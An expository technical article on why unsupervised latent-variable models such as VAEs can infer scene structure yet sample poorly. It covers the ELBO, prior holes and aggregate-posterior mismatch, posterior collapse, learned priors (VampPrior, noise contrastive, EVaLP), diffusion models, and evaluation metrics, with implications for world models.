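# Inferring structure versus sampling scenes in unsupervised latent-variable models, and what it means for world models

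## Latent variables, inference and sampling

A latent-variable model explains each observation through unobserved quantities. For a photograph of a table, these might be the number of objects on it and each object's position, size and appearance. Researchers train such models on unlabeled images and use them for inference, which means working out the hidden quantities behind a given image, and for sampling, which means producing a new image that could have come from the same collection. A model that does inference well often doesn't sample well, even though both rely on the same model of how images come about. *GENESIS* (Engelcke, Kosiorek et al., 2019) pointed to two systems that split scenes into objects without labels but offer no principled way to generate a new scene. *Generative Neurosymbolic Machines* (Jiang and Ahn, 2020) made the same criticism of most object-based models of the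 time.

This gap matters for world models, which are learned models that predict how an environment changes, usually in response to an agent's actions. If a world model can generate situations the agent has not met, the agent can compare plans before acting. The agent can also use simulated experience to improve its behaviour, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains.

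### The generative model and the encoder

*Tutorial on Variational Autoencoders* (Doersch, 2016) explains latent variables with handwritten digits. Suppose a program has to draw a digit pixel by pixel. If the left half of the image shows the left half of a 5, the right half should not belong to a 0, so it helps to choose the digit before drawing it. That choice is a latent variable, written $z$, and someone who sees only the finished image $x$ has to infer it.

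The model needs two distributions. The prior $p(z)$ is its distribution over latents before any image comes in. The decoder $p(x|z)$, usually a neural network, turns a latent into a distribution over images. To generate, one draws $z$ from the prior and then $x$ from the decoder. The probability that the model assigns to a particular image adds up all the ways of arriving at it:

$$p(x) = \int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

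Each possible $z$ contributes according to how well it accounts for $x$, weighted by how probable it is under the prior.

The usual prior is a standard Gaussian, in which every entry of $z$ is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. Doersch argues that this simple prior is enough even for real images, where slant, speed of writing and stroke width are related, because a flexible enough function can turn Gaussian draws into draws from any other distribution. In two dimensions, for example, the function $z/10 + z/\lVert z\rVert$ turns a round cloud of points into a ring. The first layers of a decoder could similarly turn independent Gaussian draws into related values of slant and stroke width, and the later layers could render the image. This argument is about what a decoder can represent, and it doesn't establish whether training will find such a decoder.

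Training should make $p(x)$ high for the images in the data set, but for a neural decoder the integral that defines $p(x)$ has no workable formula. Approximating it by averaging $p(x|z)$ over many latents drawn from the prior does not work well either, because $p(x|z)$ is close to zero for almost every $z$. Doersch estimates that even an accurate digit generator would have to produce many thousands of samples before one came close enough to a given handwritten 2.

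*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which gets around this with a second network, the encoder $q(z|x)$. The encoder takes an image and returns a distribution over the latents that could plausibly have produced it, usually a Gaussian with a separate mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each entry of $z$. The exact distribution over latents given the image is the posterior $p(z|x)$. Bayes' rule defines it, but computing it requires the same intractable $p(x)$. The encoder approximates this posterior, so it is also called the approximate posterior.

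### KL divergence and the training objective

The VAE's objective uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution serves as a stand-in for another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\log q(z) - \log p(z)\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log q - \log p$ over values drawn from $q$. It is also the average number of extra bits per draw needed to compress values from $q$ with a code designed for $p$ instead of $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

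The order of the two distributions in a KL divergence matters. A comment under the blog post *six and a half intuitions for kl divergence* gives an example in which $p$ has two peaks and $q$ has one, sitting on top of one of them. $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is small, exactly one bit if the peaks are equal and far apart, because $p$ covers everything that $q$ produces. $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is large, because half of the draws from $p$ land where $q$ has almost no mass. The VAE uses the first order, with the encoder's distribution as $q$ and the prior as $p$, so the penalty is large when the encoder puts latents where the prior has little mass, and small when it leaves part of the prior uncovered.

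To get from here to an objective one can compute, start with Bayes' rule in the form $p(x) = p(x|z)\,p(z)/p(z|x)$, which holds for every $z$. Take logarithms, add and subtract $\log q(z|x)$, and average over latents drawn from the encoder. The result is an identity:

$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x))$$

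The first term measures reconstruction. It is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image $x$, given a latent sampled from the encoder's output for $x$. For a Gaussian decoder with fixed variance, this equals the negative squared pixel error divided by twice the variance, up to a constant.

The second term is a penalty that grows as the encoder's output for this image departs from the prior. For a Gaussian encoder and a standard Gaussian prior, each entry of $z$ adds $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$ to the penalty. An entry with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ for every image adds nothing, but it also carries no information about the image. An entry with $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$ adds about 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits.

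The last term is the encoder's error, its distance from the exact posterior. It cannot be computed, but it is never negative, so the first two terms sum to at most $\log p(x)$. Their sum is therefore called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, where "evidence" means $p(x)$. Training adjusts both networks to raise the ELBO. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, call this "two for one" because it roughly improves the generative model's likelihood and also moves the encoder closer to the exact posterior.

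The two terms of the ELBO conflict, because reconstruction is better when each image has a narrow, distinctive latent distribution, while the KL term pushes every image's distribution toward the prior. Practitioners often put a weight on the KL term to set the balance, and in some systems they nearly turn it off. According to *Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (2025), the weight is often about one millionth in latent diffusion, where the VAE only compresses images and a separate network learns to generate the compressed codes. Shiohara (2026), in *Empirical Variational Autoencoder*, links the conflict to the fact that large image generators now use VAE-style models more often as compressors than as generators.

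### Reconstructing, editing and sampling

A trained VAE supports three operations, and demonstrations of one can easily pass for evidence about another.

Reconstruction starts from an existing image. The encoder maps the image to a distribution over latents, and the decoder turns a sample from that distribution, or its mean, back into an image. Comparing the output with the input shows how much of the image the latent preserves.

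Editing starts the same way, but a person changes part of the latent by hand before decoding it, such as the entry meant to control an object's horizontal position. If the object moves and nothing else changes, the entry represents position as the designer hoped. The person chose only that change, and the rest of the scene came from a real image. In some demonstrations, a person sets all the latents by hand and so chooses the entire composition of the new image.

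Sampling has no input image, so one discards the encoder, as Doersch notes, then draws $z$ from the prior and decodes it. The entries of $z$ all come from the model and have to fit together, but no real image guarantees that they do. Jiang and Ahn use the term density-based generation, meaning that new images should show the frequencies and dependencies of the data without anyone setting latents by hand.

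Of reconstruction, editing and sampling, only sampling tests the density that the model has learned. Replacing the prior with a completely different distribution after training would change the samples but leave every reconstruction and edit the same, because reconstruction and editing don't use the prior once training is over. The plain autoencoder is the extreme case, since it has an encoder and a decoder but no prior at all. It can reconstruct accurately, but decoding a random code usually produces something meaningless, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes.

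The KL term is meant to prevent this by keeping the encoder's outputs near the prior, but it succeeds only in part. Doersch trained a VAE on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and decoded draws from the prior. Most of the results looked realistic, but a significant number fell between two digits, such as a shape halfway between a 7 and a 9. Doersch attributes these to the decoder being a smooth function of a continuous latent, so it must produce intermediate shapes as the latent moves from one digit to another. A more general cause is that the decoder learned from latents the encoder produced, and their distribution over the whole data set, the aggregate posterior $q(z)$, need not match the prior. A scene with several objects gives the entries of $z$ many more ways to be inconsistent with each other than these single-digit images do.

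### Roles and values

Models of scenes usually divide the latent into parts. Jiang and Ahn describe what this changes by splitting the encoder's work into two functions. Variable binding determines a latent's role, for example that a certain entry stands for an object's horizontal position. Value inference determines the latent's value in a given image.

An ordinary VAE learns both together. After training, the binding is fixed and only the values vary from image to image. The independent prior encourages each entry of the latent vector to take on its own meaning, but in practice the meanings remain mixed, and "position" may be spread across the whole vector. A single vector like this, whose entries have no role assigned in advance, is called a distributed latent.

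In a structured latent, the designer fixes what each variable represents beforehand, and the encoder only infers the values. Jiang and Ahn call the parts with fixed roles "symbolic". Their model describes each object by its presence, position, depth and appearance. Presence is a yes-or-no variable. For horizontal position, they describe passing a Gaussian number through the sigmoid function, which maps it to between 0 and 1, and multiplying the result by the image width. In an image 128 pixels wide, a latent value of 0 means pixel 64 and a value of 1 means roughly pixel 94. Appearance remains a small distributed vector, since nobody knows how to list in advance everything an object might look like.

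Structured latents are easy to read and edit, and they leave the encoder less to learn, but Jiang and Ahn argue that they make it harder to generate samples that match the data. With a distributed latent, the decoder can learn to map a simple prior to the data distribution. With a structured latent, the meaning of each number is already fixed, so if the designer puts independent priors on the positions of objects whose positions depend on each other, the model cannot correct the mistake. The argument applies to priors fixed by hand and does not rule out a learned prior over structured latents. Jiang and Ahn went on to build such a prior, using a distributed vector to generate the structured latents.

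### The MNIST-4 images

Jiang and Ahn tested their model on MNIST-4, a data set whose rules are simple enough to check by eye. Each image has one handwritten digit in each quadrant. The class $c$ of the top-left digit is a random integer from 0 to 6, and the class rises by one with each quadrant clockwise, so the bottom-left digit is $c+3$. The top-left digit is at a random position in its quadrant, and the other three mirror that position across the image's horizontal and vertical centre lines.

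To infer the structure of an image showing the digits 3, 4, 5, 6 clockwise, a model has to identify four objects, the position of each, and an appearance vector for each that can distinguish a 3 from a 4. It can do this one quadrant at a time. The ink in the bottom-right quadrant is enough to identify the digit there as a 5, so a model could encode it correctly without learning how it relates to its neighbours. Neither reconstruction nor editing requires the model to learn that relationship. If the appearance of the 3 is swapped for that of an 8, a good decoder will draw a crisp 8 next to a 4, even though the resulting image breaks the rule.

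Sampling valid scenes requires the connections between quadrants. There are 10,000 ways to put digit classes into four quadrants, and the rule allows seven of them. Suppose a model has learned exactly how often each class appears in each quadrant, so that it draws 0 to 6 with equal probability at top left, 1 to 7 at top right, and so on, but draws each quadrant independently. Given the first digit, each of the other three matches it one time in seven, so all three match one time in 343, or about 0.3% of the time. This doesn't include the further requirement that the positions mirror each other. The same model could still encode and reconstruct every image in the data set without a mistake.

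## Why samples fail where reconstructions succeed

A VAE can reconstruct images almost perfectly and still generate poor ones from its prior. NVAE, a deep VAE that divides its latent into 30 groups, is an example. In *A Contrastive Learning Approach for Training Variational Autoencoder Priors*, Aneja, Schwing and colleagues (2020) report its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) on small photographs of celebrities' faces. FID measures the distance between feature statistics of real and generated images, so lower is better. NVAE's reconstructions score 1.03 and its samples 13.48, although the same decoder produces both and only the latents differ.

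During training, the decoder's latents come from a two-step draw. First comes a random training image, then a random $z$ from the encoder's output for that image. Taken over the whole data set, these latents follow the aggregate posterior:

$$q(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} q(z|x_n)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images. With MNIST's 60,000 images and a Gaussian encoder, $q(z)$ is a mixture of 60,000 small Gaussians. To generate a new image, the model instead draws $z$ from the prior $p(z)$. A prior hole is a region where $p(z)$ is high but $q(z)$ is close to zero.

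The ELBO does not train the decoder to produce good outputs in a hole. Its KL term involves only the encoder and the prior, and its reconstruction term, the only one that includes the decoder, averages over latents from the encoder. *Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018) concludes that the decoder is "completely unconstrained by the ELBO" in such regions, so its output there depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2024) describes the problem as a distribution shift, in which a network receives inputs unlike those in its training.

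### Splitting the KL term

One might expect the KL term to prevent holes, since it pulls every image's latent distribution toward the prior. Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, worked out how much of the term actually does this. Take the average KL over the data set, and add and subtract $\log q(z)$ inside the expectation:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x_n)\,\|\,p(z)) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x_n)}\left[\log\frac{q(z|x_n)}{q(z)}\right] + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x_n)}\left[\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right]$$

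The ratio $q(z)/p(z)$ doesn't depend on $n$. Averaging it over images and then over each image's latents is therefore the same as averaging it over draws from $q(z)$, which gives $\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\|p(z))$. The sum containing $q(z|x_n)/q(z)$ is the mutual information between image and latent, so

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x_n)\,\|\,p(z)) = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The information $I(x;z)$ measures how well one could guess from a latent alone which training image it came from. It is zero if the encoder gives the same output for every image. With $N$ training images, its maximum is $\log N$, reached when each latent could have come from only one image. For 60,000 images, that is 11.0 nats. The other part of the ELBO's average KL term, $\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\|p(z))$, measures the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior. It is the only part of the ELBO that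 depends on the prior.

Hoffman and Johnson measured both parts in a basic VAE trained on black-and-white MNIST digits, with three sizes of latent (all figures in nats):

| Latent dimensions | ELBO | Average KL | Information | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −129.63 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | −88.95 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | −87.45 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

The two-dimensional model has almost no mismatch, but it reconstructs badly. Its reconstruction term (the ELBO plus the KL) is about −122 nats, compared with −67 for the 20-dimensional model. In the two larger models, the information is close to its maximum, so the encoder's outputs for different images hardly overlap. Nearly half of the KL in these models is mismatch.

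If $q(z)$ were the prior cut off outside some region, 9.53 nats would mean that the region held about one prior draw in 14,000. The real $q(z)$ has no such sharp edge, and most samples from MNIST models do look like digits, so on data this simple the decoder must extrapolate well over much of the space between encodings. It may not do so for harder images.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a VAE with a single latent number is trained on a data set with two equally common types of image. The encoder maps one type to a Gaussian centred at +1 and the other to a Gaussian centred at −1, both with standard deviation 0.1. The prior is the standard Gaussian. The aggregate posterior has mean 0 and variance 1.01, so it nearly matches the prior if we compare only means and variances.

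The prior, however, is highest at zero, where the aggregate posterior is practically empty. About 71% of prior draws fall more than three standard deviations from both clusters, with 52% between them and 19% beyond them. About 38% of prior draws land within 0.5 of zero, but only about one training latent in 3.5 million does. More than a third of this model's samples therefore come from latents that the decoder essentially never received in training, even though every reconstruction could be flawless.

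The KL for each image is $\tfrac12(1 + 0.01 - 1 - \ln 0.01)$, or 2.31 nats. The clusters don't overlap, so you can tell from a latent which of the two types of image it came from. That information accounts for $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats of the KL. The remaining 1.61 nats are the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior.

That is a small penalty for a prior whose samples usually miss the clusters, because $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ increases little when $q$ leaves part of the prior uncovered. The hole increases it only because the prior places probability there instead of on the clusters. The opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, is about 18 nats here, but the ELBO doesn't contain it.

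Either a prior made of two narrow Gaussians at +1 and −1 or a more flexible encoder would remove the mismatch. Rezende and Viola show that, with an unrestricted encoder and decoder, the best ELBO comes from dividing the latent space into regions of equal prior probability, one for each training image. In the example, one type would get the positive half of the bell curve and the other the negative half, shapes that an encoder limited to Gaussians cannot output. The KL would fall to 0.69 nats, all of it information, and the aggregate posterior would equal the prior.

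### The KL weight and GECO

The usual remedy is to leave the distributions as they are and change $\beta$, the weight on the KL term. But $\beta$ scales the information and the mismatch by the same factor.

If a higher weight on the KL term moves the example's encoder to centres at ±0.866 with standard deviation 0.5, the KL drops from 2.31 to 0.693 nats and the mismatch from 1.61 to 0.107. The hole is much shallower, since the aggregate posterior now has nearly half the prior's density at zero. But the information also drops, from 0.693 to 0.586 nats, and about 4% of the latents for each type fall on the other type's side of zero.

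Rezende and Viola show that, for a Gaussian decoder, the best output at a given $z$ is an average of the training images, weighted in proportion to how likely the encoder is to produce $z$ from each one. At zero, this average is an even blend of the two types. When the encodings of different images overlap, their reconstructions blur. Raising the weight on the KL term therefore shrinks the holes but blurs the reconstructions.

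Dutta, Amballa and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs*, saw this trade-off when they trained several VAEs with different KL weights and fitted a more flexible prior to each. At very high weights, the flexible prior did not help because the aggregate posterior already matched the Gaussian. Samples were poor with every prior because the VAE had not learned to reconstruct. At low weights, the flexible prior gave much better samples than the Gaussian.

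Choosing $\beta$ is awkward in practice, since the best value changes with the data set and the architecture, and the number itself has no visible meaning. Rezende and Viola proposed Generalized ELBO with Constrained Optimization (GECO), which replaces the weight with a target for reconstruction. The training problem becomes

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - g(z)\rVert^2\right] \le \kappa^2,$$

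where $g(z)$ is the decoder's output and $\kappa^2$ is the error one is willing to accept. A multiplier $\lambda$ on the reconstruction constraint turns this into a single loss. During training, $\lambda$ rises while the error is above the tolerance and falls once it is below. It corresponds to $1/\beta$, so GECO adjusts the KL weight automatically.

*Learning Hierarchical Priors in VAEs* describes the same problem as a search for a saddle point, in which the encoder and decoder lower the loss while $\lambda$ raises it. *Dynamic Narrowing of VAE Bottlenecks Using GECO and L0 Regularization* (2020) argues that a tolerance on reconstruction is much more tangible than a latent-space parameter because its effect is visible in the images. Rezende and Viola had also noticed that some high-capacity VAEs end up with a large KL because they push the reconstruction error far below what a person could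 see, and a tolerance prevents this.

In the two-cluster example, GECO would widen the clusters until the blur reached the permitted level. With a strict tolerance, the clusters would stay narrow and the hole would remain. GECO makes the trade-off easier to control, but it doesn't separate information from mismatch.

### Posterior collapse

If the KL weight is high enough, the encoder outputs the standard Gaussian for every image. The average KL is then zero, so there is no mismatch and no hole, but the latent carries no information about the image. This is called posterior collapse, and it can happen in some entries of $z$ or in all of them.

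Posterior collapse does not always hurt sampling. With an uninformative latent, a weak decoder can only return an average image, but a strong decoder that generates an image pixel by pixel, or a sentence word by word, can model the data without using $z$. Such a model samples well but infers no structure from its input. Object models that can parse a scene but cannot compose one have the opposite problem.

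Collapse can occur even when optimization succeeds. *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) gives an example in which it is among the best solutions. Let $x = \theta z + \epsilon$, where $z$ has variance 1 and the noise $\epsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2 - \theta^2$. The variance of $x$ is $\sigma^2$ for any $\theta$, so every choice gives the same distribution of data. The exact posterior is always Gaussian, so the encoder can match it and the ELBO is equally good for every $\theta$. With $\sigma = 1$, the training objective therefore doesn't favor $\theta = 0.9$, where the latent carries about 0.83 nats of information, over $\theta = 0$, where it carries none.

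Yacoby and colleagues also constructed a case in which the objective favours a wrong model. The true posterior had correlated entries, which the encoder could not represent. A model with the wrong data distribution but simpler posteriors achieved a loss of 0.196, compared with 0.532 for the true model, and its aggregate posterior did not match the prior. They suggest first training the generative model under constraints that keep its latents Gaussian, then fitting the encoder. On four small synthetic data sets, the aggregate posterior matched the prior better than with standard training, but none of these data sets was as complex as photographs.

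Fixes for collapse often create holes. In *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that a standard VAE for text had collapsed but had no hole problem. They then tried established fixes, such as a lower KL weight, "free bits" (which removes the KL penalty up to a set number of nats) and a normalization layer that forces the KL above a minimum. These restored information to the latent, but they also opened a gap between the aggregate posterior and the prior. As the decomposition shows, relaxing the whole KL term also weakens the penalty on that mismatch.

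Zhang and colleagues instead penalize the mismatch but not the information. Estimating the mismatch requires $q(z)$, which they approximate from the images in each training batch. This limits the method, because a latent then only has to distinguish its image from the others in the batch. That takes at most 3.5 nats of information for a batch of 32 images, compared with 11.0 for all of MNIST. *Matching Aggregate Posteriors in the Variational Autoencoder* (Saha, Joshi and Whitaker, 2023) has a similar aim, but approximates $q(z)$ with a sum of small Gaussians centered on a random subset of encodings. Both methods keep the simple prior and reshape the encoder's output to fit it.

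### Priors that move toward the encoder

The alternative is to leave the encoder free to place its latents and fit the prior to them. Since the prior appears only in the mismatch term, the prior that maximizes the ELBO for a given encoder is the aggregate posterior. But evaluating its density requires a sum over the whole training set, which *Hierarchical VAE with a Diffusion-based VampPrior* (2024) calls infeasible because of the memory it could need. Such a prior can also overfit, because it essentially memorizes the training data, as Bauer and Mnih point out in *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2019). When encodings hardly overlap, as in Hoffman and Johnson's larger models, drawing from $q(z)$ amounts to picking a training image and reconstructing it. A useful prior has to cover the encodings while leaving some probability for images between them.

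Tomczak and Welling (2017), in *VAE with a VampPrior*, approximate the aggregate posterior with a much smaller mixture:

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q(z|u_k)$$

The $u_k$ are pseudo-inputs, artificial images that training adjusts along with the networks. The encoder maps each one to a Gaussian, and together these Gaussians form the prior. In the two-cluster example, two pseudo-inputs, one resembling each type of image, would eliminate the 1.61 nats of mismatch. Sampling is fast because it only requires picking a $u_k$ at random and drawing from its Gaussian. On real data $K$ is often several hundred, and each pseudo-input is as large as an image, so the prior can have hundreds of thousands of parameters.

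Stirn, Rajagopal and colleagues (2026), in *VampPrior Unleashed*, identified a conflict in this design. The encoder sets the widths of the Gaussians for both real images and pseudo-inputs. Those for real images should be narrow so that the decoder gets a precise latent, but those for pseudo-inputs should be broad because a hundred of them have to cover the space of 60,000 encodings. The paper's fix keeps the encoder's means but gives each prior component its own trainable covariance.

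The new version had a better average than the other in all 36 configurations tested on MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). The log-likelihood per image rose by up to 2.8 nats on MNIST and 2.1 on FashionMNIST when the pseudo-inputs started as training images, and by up to 3.6 on MNIST when they started as noise. Reconstruction also improved, and the KL term fell by roughly 0.8 to 1.7 nats, so this was not simply a different position on the trade-off that $\beta$ controls. Likelihood doesn't directly measure how the samples look.

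Bauer and Mnih's method, learned accept/reject sampling, filters the Gaussian prior. A small network $a(z)$ gives each latent a probability of acceptance. The sampler draws from the Gaussian, keeps the draw with probability $a(z)$, and otherwise tries again. To limit computation, if it rejects 99 draws, it accepts the hundredth automatically. On MNIST, the negative log-likelihood fell from 84.97 to 83.03 nats.

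Bauer and Mnih could isolate the effect of the prior because the filter can be added to a trained VAE. With the encoder and decoder frozen, the reconstruction error stayed at 63.2 nats and the KL fell from 25.8 to 24.1. Training everything together lowered both the reconstruction error and the KL, and gave a slightly better ELBO. They then ranked 10,000 prior draws by acceptance probability. Draws with probabilities near 1 decoded to clean digits, while those below one in ten billion looked poor. This is fairly direct evidence that bad samples come from particular regions of the latent space.

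However, the filter accepts only 1.5% of draws on average. With a cap of 100 tries, it needs about 52 draws per sample, and about 22% of the final distribution is still the unfiltered Gaussian. Without a cap, the likelihood improved to 82.67, but the filter accepted only two draws in a million.

### Noise contrastive and energy-based priors

Aneja and colleagues get a similar correction from a classifier. They train a VAE in the ordinary way, freeze it, and train a classifier $D(z)$ to distinguish the encoder's latents from prior draws. The best possible classifier outputs $q(z)/(q(z)+p(z))$, so

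$$r(z) = \frac{D(z)}{1 - D(z)} = \frac{q(z)}{p(z)},$$

which is exactly the factor that turns the prior into the aggregate posterior. They call the result a noise contrastive prior. In the two-cluster example, $r$ is about 8.2 at the centre of a cluster and practically zero midway between the clusters. To generate an image, they draw a set of candidates from the original prior and pick one with probability proportional to $r(z)$. The set has to be large. With five candidates in the example, all five would miss both clusters about 18% of the time. Aneja and colleagues used 5,000.

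The new prior improved the FID from 48.12 to 41.28 for a small VAE with a single latent vector, trained on faces at 64 by 64 pixels (CelebA-64). Decoding latents from the aggregate posterior gave 36.01, the best score any prior could achieve with this decoder. The new prior closed a little more than half of the gap, and the 36 points that would remain even with the best prior come from the encoder and decoder.

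NVAE has a much better decoder, so the prior accounted for most of its error. When Aneja and colleagues trained one classifier for each group of NVAE's latents, the FID fell from 13.48 to 5.25 on CelebA-64 and from 51.71 to 24.08 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The CIFAR-10 score is still far above the reconstruction score of 2.67.

Using more candidates improves the FID but slows sampling. NVAE took 0.34 seconds to generate a face with five candidates per group, at an FID of 11.75, and ten seconds with 5,000, at an FID of 5.25. The method also needs a base prior that is already fairly close to the aggregate posterior. If they are far apart, the classifier separates them easily and never learns how large the density ratio is.

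Dutta and colleagues' prior, called EVaLP, keeps the idea of reweighting and avoids most of the sampling cost. It multiplies the Gaussian $p_0(z)$ by a learned factor:

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-f(z)}\,p_0(z)$$

The function $f$ is an energy, which is low for likely latents and high for unlikely ones, and $Z$ makes the total probability equal 1. $Z$ is usually hard to compute, so standard training methods avoid computing it by taking long chains of small random steps through the latent space, which is slow.

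EVaLP trains a second network, the sampler, alongside $f$. The sampler turns Gaussian noise into latents and learns to give them low energy while staying close to $p_0$. $f$ learns to assign low energy to the frozen encoder's latents and high energy to the sampler's. If training works perfectly, the sampler's distribution matches the one defined by the energy. Generation takes a single pass through the sampler, optionally followed by resampling by energy.

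Dutta and colleagues report these FID scores for small VAEs with a single latent vector. The Gaussian mixture row comes from a different kind of autoencoder, whose encoder is not random.

| Prior | MNIST | CelebA-64 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 19.34 | 48.73 | 108.6 |
| Noise contrastive | 13.64 | 41.30 | 92.33 |
| Invertible network fitted to the latents | 15.05 | 39.90 | 84.21 |
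| EVaLP, single pass | 9.21 | 38.96 | 77.17 |
| EVaLP, choosing among 500 candidates | 8.10 | 35.90 | 76.43 |
| Gaussian mixture, regularized autoencoder | 8.69 | 47.97 | 74.16 |

EVaLP took 0.79 milliseconds per image in a single pass, while the noise contrastive prior took 5.55 milliseconds with 5,000 candidates. EVaLP's best CelebA-64 score is about the same as the 36.01 that Aneja and colleagues measured for reconstructions with a very similar VAE, so a better prior probably would not have improved the score much.

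On CIFAR-10 the simple Gaussian mixture still did best, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to the limits of the decoder that EVaLP inherits. They also measured the distance between the prior and the aggregate posterior directly. It fell from 0.353 for the Gaussian to 0.298 for the noise contrastive prior and 0.245 for EVaLP with resampling, so almost 70% of the original distance remained.

EVaLP improved NVAE less, where it replaces the prior of only the top group of latents. It lowered the FID on CelebA-64 from 15.69 to 13.71, a much smaller gain than Aneja and colleagues got by correcting every group. Using classifiers, they also found that the top groups, which control the overall layout of a face, already matched the prior quite well. In a deep VAE of this kind, most of the mismatch seems to be in the lower groups.

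### How diffusion models avoid the hole

In all of these methods, a learned encoder decides where the latents go and something else then has to catch up. A diffusion model fixes the encoder in advance. De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker present it as a VAE with many layers of latents, each a noisier copy of the image:

$$z_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, $\alpha_t$ shrinks toward 0 and $\sigma_t$ grows toward 1. At $t = 1$ nothing of the image remains, so $q(z_1|x)$ is the standard Gaussian for every $x$. The aggregate posterior, which averages over all images, therefore equals the prior by construction. If the two image types are the numbers +1 and −1, and the process stops at $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.995$, the KL of $q(z_t|x)$ from the prior is already down to about 0.005 nats.

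At the last noise level of a diffusion model, as in a fully collapsed VAE, the latents match the prior and carry no information about the image. But the diffusion model doesn't have to generate the image from $z_1$ in one step. A network learns to remove noise at every level, and sampling runs from pure noise back to a clean image, adding a little detail at a time. The match with the prior guarantees only that sampling starts from the right distribution. Each step works on the output of the one before, so the network's errors can still push the latents away from those in training, much as a world model can drift when it predicts from its own predictions.

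A drawback of pure diffusion models is that their latents don't describe the image in any useful way. No entry of any latent stands for an object, its position or its size. De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker note that each $z_t$ has as many dimensions as the image and generally has no semantic meaning, whereas a deep VAE's upper layers can hold learned, increasingly abstract descriptions. Latent diffusion combines the two kinds of model.

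## Structure, likelihood and sample quality are separate properties

Bauer and Mnih judged their filtered prior by log-likelihood, and Aneja and colleagues judged theirs by FID. Neither metric measures whether the latents describe the objects in an image, so structure has to be measured separately. A model can do well on structure, likelihood or sample quality while failing on the other two.

### The measures and their blind spots

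The usual score for splitting a scene into objects is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares the model's segmentation with the true one. For every pair of pixels, the two segmentations agree if both put the pixels in the same segment or both put them in different segments. The share of agreeing pairs is the Rand index $R$, and the adjustment rescales it:

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{R - \mathbb{E}[R]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[R]}$$

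Here $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the average for random segmentations with the same segment sizes. A perfect match scores 1, and random segmentations score 0 on average.

Researchers usually compute the ARI only on pixels that belong to true foreground objects. Engelcke and colleagues warn that this version doesn't penalise over-segmentation. If over-segmentation means splitting an object, the score does fall. With two objects of 100 pixels each, for example, cutting one in half lowers it from 1 to 0.75. The score does ignore background pixels, though, so it is still 1 if each mask covers its object and also 400 pixels of the wall behind it.

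Engelcke and colleagues suggest segmentation covering instead. For each true object, it takes the highest ratio of overlap to combined area among the predicted masks, then averages these ratios. The spilled masks in the example would score 0.2. Both measures score only the masks, and correct masks don't guarantee that each latent vector describes only its own object.

The standard measure of density estimation is the average log-likelihood of held-out images. For a VAE, Jiang and Ahn get a closer estimate than the ELBO by drawing 100 latents from the encoder, averaging $p(x|z)\,p(z)/q(z|x)$ over them and taking the logarithm. Pixel values are whole numbers, so a continuous model can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by concentrating its density on those values. Adding uniform noise to the pixels prevents this, as Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain in *A note on the evaluation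 of generative models*.

Some models can generate images but have no workable formula for the density of those images. Researchers have estimated it with Parzen windows, which place a small Gaussian around each of several thousand samples. Theis and colleagues found that on MNIST this method scored samples from a simple clustering model higher (313 nats) than samples from the true distribution (243 nats). *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) cites a finding that annealed importance sampling, which moves gradually from an easy distribution to the hard one, is about a hundred times more accurate than Parzen windows.

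FID passes real and generated images through a network trained to classify photographs. It then compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the network's features:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated. Very different distributions can share a mean and covariance. If the network had a single feature that behaved like the latent in the two-cluster example, the FID between the clusters and the standard Gaussian would be about 0.00002, even though most samples from the Gaussian fall outside both clusters.

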